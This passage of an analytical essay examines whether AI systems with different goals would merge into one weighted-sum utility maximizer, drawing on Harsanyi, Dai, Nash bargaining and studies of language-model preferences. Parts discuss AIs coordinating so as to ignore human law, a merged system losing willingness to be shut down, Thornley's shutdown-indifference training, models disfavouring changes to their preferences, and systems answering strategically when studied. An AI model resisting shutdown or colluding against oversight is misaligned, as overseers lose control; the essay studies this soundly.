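An agent that keeps losing money to exploiters has a reason to change something, but not necessarily its preferences. If the Allais agent rewrote itself before the draw as an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities, it would end up with gamble A, which it currently considers worse than the sure million. It would do better to commit to the million in advance and keep its attitude to risk.

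Competition can weed out agents that keep paying fees, whatever those agents think of the alternatives. How fast it does so depends on how often agents meet a sequence of offers that exploits them, and on how many resources it would take to obey the axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that exact expected-utility maximization is computationally intractable and, citing Adam Bales, that behaving like a maximizer can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. It also says that coherence tells us little about a system, because even a system that does nothing maximizes some utility function.

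Incompleteness is the easiest violation to keep, because an agent that leaves some options unranked can avoid sure losses without ever acting against a preference if it plans ahead and remembers what it declined. Agents can also keep making the choices Allais and Ellsberg described, but only if they can stick to a plan they would otherwise abandon. Those that can't will pay to have options taken away. Cyclic preferences are harder to keep even for agents that can stick to a plan, because every plan is worse than some other plan. Agents that violate continuity face no sure loss from doing so, but they are willing to pay real money for vanishingly small chances. We therefore can't assume that agents will have become expected-utility maximizers by the time they consider merging, especially if they violate the axioms only by leaving some options unranked.

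## Whether AI systems with different goals would merge into a weighted sum

Dai likened two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging removes some of these costs but adds a permanent one, because the people who run the new company have interests of their own. AIs that merge might avoid this problem. They could design a third AI to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, check once that the design does so, and then hand over all their information and assets to it. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent in this way.

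In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he drew two consequences. The first is that AIs that can merge would have little reason to preserve our laws, because they don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That would undermine the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people could live safely alongside far more capable machines if the same laws protected everyone's property. The second is that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently couldn't merge with an AI that doesn't, so it would be at a competitive disadvantage.

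*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem as a rule for designers, who do the merging on behalf of people who never negotiate with one another. Both uses rely on the same four premises:

1. Each system (or person) maximizes expected utility.
2. They all have the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are.
3. The merged system maximizes expected utility.
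4. The merged system shares every preference that all the members share.

If these hold, the merged system's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The premise about beliefs is easier to defend for people designing an AI to serve others than for AI systems negotiating a merger. As a commenter on the post points out, an AI might have better probability estimates than anyone it serves, and could aim at what people would want if they knew those probabilities. Two systems that merge by agreement have to start from the beliefs they already have.

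None of the premises implies that the systems would agree to merge.

### Mergers that one side would refuse

Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai published two counterexamples in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In one, an AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and a second AI wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise.

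Suppose a merged system could succeed with probability 0.95 at making paperclips or 0.9 at making staples. With equal weights, it always makes paperclips, so the staple AI expects no staples and refuses to merge. If the weight on staples is above about 0.51, the system always makes staples, and the paperclip AI refuses instead. At the weight where the two goals tie, the system's utility function gives it no reason to toss a fair coin between them.

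In the other example, two AIs with different beliefs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each would value trying its guess at 2.7 and would try it. A merged system that averages their beliefs gives each guess a probability of 0.45 and values an attempt at 1.35, less than the dollar, so it leaves the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so neither agrees to merge. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might merge only into a system that is irrational under standard decision theory.

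Commenters on the CEV post returned to the paperclip problem. Suppose that without an agreement the two AIs fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. A fair lottery between their goals would give each a 50% chance, but no expected-utility maximizer can prefer that lottery to both of its outcomes. One commenter proposed tossing the coin first and then building an expected-utility maximizer for whichever goal wins. Dai replied that the original systems would then have found the compromise themselves, and the system they built would not embody it.

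That seems right. The finished system does maximize a weighted sum, but with all the weight on one member. Both sides also have to give up their assets before the toss, because if the staple AI lost while it still controlled its factories, it could choose a war with a 30% chance of success over no chance at all.

### What language models choose

The premise that each system maximizes expected utility is the easiest of the four to test. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and made them choose "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a formula in which every outcome has an average utility plus random noise.

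Larger models chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign of completeness. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. The researchers also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The difference shrank as models grew, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the result of an election.

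A small average difference doesn't rule out Allais's choices, because those depend on how an agent treats certainty and small probabilities. A model could fit the expected-utility formula for most lotteries and still depart from it when an outcome is certain or a probability is small.

Decisiveness is also a weak test of completeness, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't decline to rank the options. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often chose "A" in either order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues read this as indifference, and their fitted utilities predicted choices better when they counted such answers as an even split. But an agent that has no ranking could answer the same way. As with the careers in law and philosophy, we would need to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then prefers it.

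*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a similar test. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the same list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should choose an outcome at least as often after an improvement as before it. On average, models met this standard across all seven versions in 59.5% of cases. The table gives results for six models, with and without reasoning before the answer.

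| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The standard is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the curves still rose overall, and when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time.

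Ajayi and colleagues treat the failures as violations of transitivity, but the preferences could equally be incomplete. As with Raleigh's reading of the two careers, we can't tell from the choices alone whether transitivity or completeness fails.

### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) think some of the inconsistency comes from models that contain several rankings at once. They asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. No single ranking with random noise could explain the cycles, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed. A mixture of up to five rankings, with one drawn at random for each answer, often predicted new choices better. In the car dilemmas,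 one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required the equivalent of nearly five.

The multi-utility agents of earlier sections prefer one option to another only if none of their utility functions ranks it lower. A model that draws a ranking at random is more like a committee that lets a randomly chosen member decide. If three options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) to two members who are equally likely to be chosen, the committee never picks the third, though both members prefer a certain 0.6 to the expected 0.5 they get from the random draw.

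Some of this variety is unrelated to values. Several models also needed more than one ranking of cities by population, which has only one correct order. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in the main one.

### Sensitivity to the question

AI systems can merge into a weighted sum only if their utilities stay the same when a question is reworded. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's answers and found that they were highly correlated across seven languages, across different wordings and labels, and when the questions came after long passages of unrelated programming text.

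In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to another place on the menu could change the value a model gave it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, which is enough for an agent making simple choices alone, but a weighted sum also depends on how strong each preference is.

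*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, model, version and subject, and don't show a stable utility function in the economist's sense. The role a model plays can also matter. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applied the method of Mazeika and colleagues to choices between tasks, and looked for a direction in the models' internal activations that predicts those choices. If preferences depend on the persona, two parties planning a merger would have to agree on which persona's utilities to put into the sum.

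### Attitudes to risk and ambiguity

Among older models, larger ones behaved more like people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that psychologists had used to show how people depart from expected utility. In one question, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In another, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a final amount of $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second.

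Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six such questions about preferences, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. But on questions about beliefs, larger models were more often correct. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility helped only a little.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models' compliance with completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that reasoning before answering raised compliance across model families. A closer examination of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found that with reasoning it used stated probabilities almost exactly as given and valued money almost linearly. An agent with a risk function so close to r(p) = p would have little tendency to make Allais's choices.

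Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve of their models, but they made each model answer in a single token (a word or part of a word), which they compare to fast, intuitive thinking in people. The two results may therefore describe different ways of using a model. Prompts can also change a model's attitude to risk. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds.

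The same model was strongly averse to ambiguity. When offered a choice between a known even chance of winning and an unknown mixture with the same expected value, it nearly always took the known chance. This may overstate its aversion, because an expected-utility maximizer that considers the two bets equally good could also choose the known one every time. A better test would lower the known chance slightly, to 48% or 45%, and see whether the model still chose it.

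*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) treats conformity to expected utility maximization as a matter of degree and measures how strongly an agent's choices respond to differences in subjective expected utility. This seems to describe current models better than a yes-or-no classification.

### From answers to actions

Choosing "A" has no consequences for a model. A merger would depend on how systems would use real resources over a long task, and there is less evidence about that.

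Mazeika and colleagues asked models some open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) came closer to testing action by offering models contracts to accept or refuse. The researchers used those decisions and the models' own estimates of success to infer utility functions for wealth, from which they estimated risk aversion. Utility rose with wealth for every model.

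Preferences might also affect how hard a system tries. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave models the same writing task and varied only the stated consequence of success, using consequences to which the model had assigned high or low utility. Judges who didn't know the consequence then rated the writing. The paper reports a gap between the measured utilities and the models' behaviour. It also describes an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

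A test like this needs tasks on which more effort can improve the result. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, urging models to try hard did not raise their scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests, presumably because the models were already doing their best. It did improve their persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, so the researchers used those tasks.

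So a utility function that predicts a system's answers may not guide what it does. *Stated values, revealed habits* suggests that the gap between stated preferences and behaviour may be even larger for language models than for people, and recommends hiding ethical choices inside realistic tasks. Over a long task, a system also follows instructions, uses tools and reacts to its earlier work. Its behaviour might be more consistent than its one-word answers because the task supplies a goal, but that goal could belong to whoever assigned the task rather than to the system.

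### Training a system to leave options unranked

Gaps in preferences may also be deliberate. Thornley proposes them to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. An agent that prefers to run longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers shutdown has a reason to cause it. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well for as long as it runs, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if either were made modestly better.

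The training method rewards an agent for doing its task but reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a run length. The agent's best strategy is then to vary the length at random and perform well whichever length comes up. Thornley and his colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. The trained agents collected coins effectively in both short and long runs, and chose between the lengths nearly at random.

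An indifferent agent would also choose randomly. To rule out indifference, researchers could add a coin to one of the runs and see whether the agent still sometimes chose each one.

### Three mergers

Suppose two systems share a computing cluster. One wants better weather forecasts and the other wants new drugs.

We begin with a gap. The forecasting system has been through Thornley's training, so it can't rank one year of operation against two. We can represent this with two utility functions, s and t. A second year adds k to s and subtracts k from t. The drug system simply values a second year at 1. By the theorem of Danan and colleagues, each utility function of the merged system must combine the drug system's function with some average of s and t. With equal weights, a second year has these values:

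| Size of k | Using s | Using t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |

If k is 0.5, the merged system prefers to keep running, whichever function it uses. If k is 3, the gap remains, but only if the merged system keeps both s and t. The Pareto principle allows it to drop t and value the second year at 2. The stricter Pareto* principle doesn't guarantee the gap either, because it allows the merged system to give the forecasting system no weight.

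Dai thought that an AI willing to be shut down couldn't merge with one that wasn't. That may be true of an AI that wants people to be able to stop it. But an AI with no preference about this can merge and lose its willingness to be shut down, without the merged system acting against any preference the original AI had.

Now suppose each system has a single utility function and is averse to ambiguity. Both believe a new cooling design has a 30% to 70% chance of working. One plan gives the whole cluster, worth 1, to the forecasting system if the design works and to the drug system if it fails. Each system values this plan at 0.3 and prefers a lottery that gives each of them a 45% chance of the cluster and otherwise leaves it idle. But the equal-weight sum is higher for the plan, at 0.5 whether or not the design works, than for the lottery, at 0.45.

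Gajdos and colleagues proved that no merged system can give weight to both members here while satisfying the Pareto principle and their other conditions. A merged system could add up the members' cautious values and choose the lottery, but that choice would violate dominance. Or it could ignore ambiguity and follow the plan that both members like less.

If the systems had the same goals, this conflict would disappear. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they tentatively attribute this to overlapping training data. Such systems would be easier to merge but would gain less from merging.

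In the last case the systems know all the probabilities but weight risks by rank, with r(p) = p². They can split the cluster, which is worth 0.4 to each, or toss a coin for all of it, which is worth 0.25 to each, so both prefer the split. A merged system that adds up their values also prefers the split, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. A merged system that compares the total utility in each state prefers the coin toss, because the total is 1 whichever way the coin lands, compared with 0.8 for the split. No formula for combining the members' utilities can satisfy both dominance and the Pareto principle in every case like this, so the designer has to give up one of them.

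A company that owned both systems could try to remove the problem by training them. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to match preset levels of risk aversion closely. But two systems merging by agreement would both have to consent to such training, and each would judge the offer by its existing risk attitude.

### Agreements without a common utility function

Instead of agreeing on shared goals, the systems could sign a contract for a joint policy that specifies how they will use their resources in each situation. Each system signs if it prefers the contract to acting alone. The two ambiguity-averse systems can agree to the lottery, and the two risk-weighting systems can agree to the split. If the systems have different beliefs, they can also adopt a policy that shifts weight towards whichever system predicts better. The contract needs enforcement, but it can work even if no utility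 function would make the same choices.

Gaps are harder to accommodate. A system that can't rank the contract against its present situation may just stay where it is.

When several contracts would suit both sides, they still have to choose one. John Nash proposed a rule for this in 1950. If the members get utilities d₁ and d₂ when talks fail, they should choose the available option that maximizes

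(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Nash's rule picks the point that maximizes the product of the members' gains, uᵢ − dᵢ, where uᵢ is member i's utility at that point and dᵢ is their utility if there is no agreement. The choice doesn't depend on the scales of the utility functions, because multiplying one member's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves their order the same. So the rule doesn't require comparing utilities between members. It also determines the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. At the chosen point, each member's implied weight is proportional to 1 / (uᵢ − dᵢ).

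Take our outcomes x, y and z, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and allow lotteries over them.

| Utilities if talks fail | Nash's choice | Utilities agreed | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | z for sure | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 62.5% chance of z, 37.5% chance of x | (0.75, 0.375) | 0.6 and 0.4 |

In the second row, agent 1 has a better alternative to agreement and gets a better deal. A weighted-sum agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would value both x and z at 0.6, so it would be indifferent between all mixtures of them. Maximizing the sum is therefore compatible with the bargain but doesn't determine it, which is the same problem as in the paperclip case. The weights also depend on what happens if talks fail, so a system could gain by building weapons or by exaggerating how well it would do alone.

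Nash assumed that members maximize expected utility. If members have incomplete preferences, the Nash product can vary with the utility functions chosen to represent them. Members who weight risks by rank can still multiply the values they assign to each option. In the cluster example, splitting the cluster scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the coin toss scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so they split the cluster.

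Scott Garrabrant's 2022 essays on geometric rationality use a product like Nash's to guide how an agent should combine its parts, as well as to settle disputes. His approach takes a geometric average of utilities instead of the arithmetic average used in a weighted sum. With equal weights, x and y each score √(1 × 0) = 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The merged agent therefore prefers the toss to getting either x or y for certain, which is what the paperclip and staple AIs needed.

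Garrabrant accepts that this violates independence. It also violates dominance, because the agent prefers a sure outcome worth 0.3 to both members over either x or y, but prefers the toss over that sure outcome. Like other agents that give up dominance, a geometric agent must therefore be able to keep to a plan.

The systems could also stay separate and trade. The drug system might buy computing time in winter, when the forecasts need less of it. Neither has to disclose its utility function or adopt the other's beliefs, and each can keep any gaps in its preferences. Trade brings back the costs that Dai wanted to avoid, but it also lets each side leave a bad arrangement.

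### Whether a merger would still be attractive

AI systems can have reason to avoid a fight even if they don't maximize expected utility, and aversion to risk or ambiguity can strengthen that reason. The paperclip AI had a 30% chance of winning a war and a 50% chance if it agreed to a coin toss. An expected-utility maximizer would value the toss less than twice as much as the war. With r(p) = p², the AI would value the war at 0.09 and the toss at 0.25, nearly three times as much. If it were ambiguity averse and put its chance of winning the war anywhere between 10% and 50%, it would value the war at 0.1 and the toss at 0.5. The agreement that such systems reach need not be a weighted sum, however.

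A merged system can also be useful without satisfying every premise exactly. In Nakamura's example of two agents with slightly different beliefs, the merged agent went against a preference they shared only when the stakes were very small. Two systems might accept a few mistakes of that size if merging meant they no longer had to monitor each other.

The AI systems don't necessarily need to write down their utility functions either, because they could train a successor on their choices. Mazeika and colleagues did something like this with simulated people. For each question, they had a language model play six citizens with profiles from US census data, then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the citizens' votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

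Voting produced a merged agent of a sort, but votes don't record how much each voter stands to gain or lose. Four citizens who would each gain 1 outvote two who would each lose 3, although the sum is −2. Two AIs with different goals would probably want a method that accounts for how strongly each prefers one outcome to another, and they would need to know those strengths to use it.

The main practical objection is that AI systems might not be able to find out one another's goals. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and that reading one another's code would help them cooperate about as much as looking at one another's brain scans would help people. Much better interpretability (methods for working out what goes on inside a model) might change this. Watching what a system does isn't enough, because the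 same choice fits different utilities if the system's beliefs are different, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out. A system that knows it is being studied before a merger also has a reason to choose strategically.

Dai's argument depends less on Harsanyi's theorem than on his expectation that one check of the new AI's design would replace endless supervision. If the new AI is a neural network whose goals vary with the prompt, one check can't guarantee much, and the members will have given up their assets by the time they discover a mistake. The members may also dislike being changed. In the experiments of Mazeika and colleagues, larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

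For systems like today's, then, limited contracts and trade look more practical than a full merger. The systems can start with small agreements, check whether the other side keeps them, and withdraw if it doesn't. Better verification would strengthen the case for merging, whatever form the merged system's preferences took. Until then, separate systems would still need a way to enforce their agreements, which gives them a reason to want the kind of shared law that Hanson hoped would also protect people.
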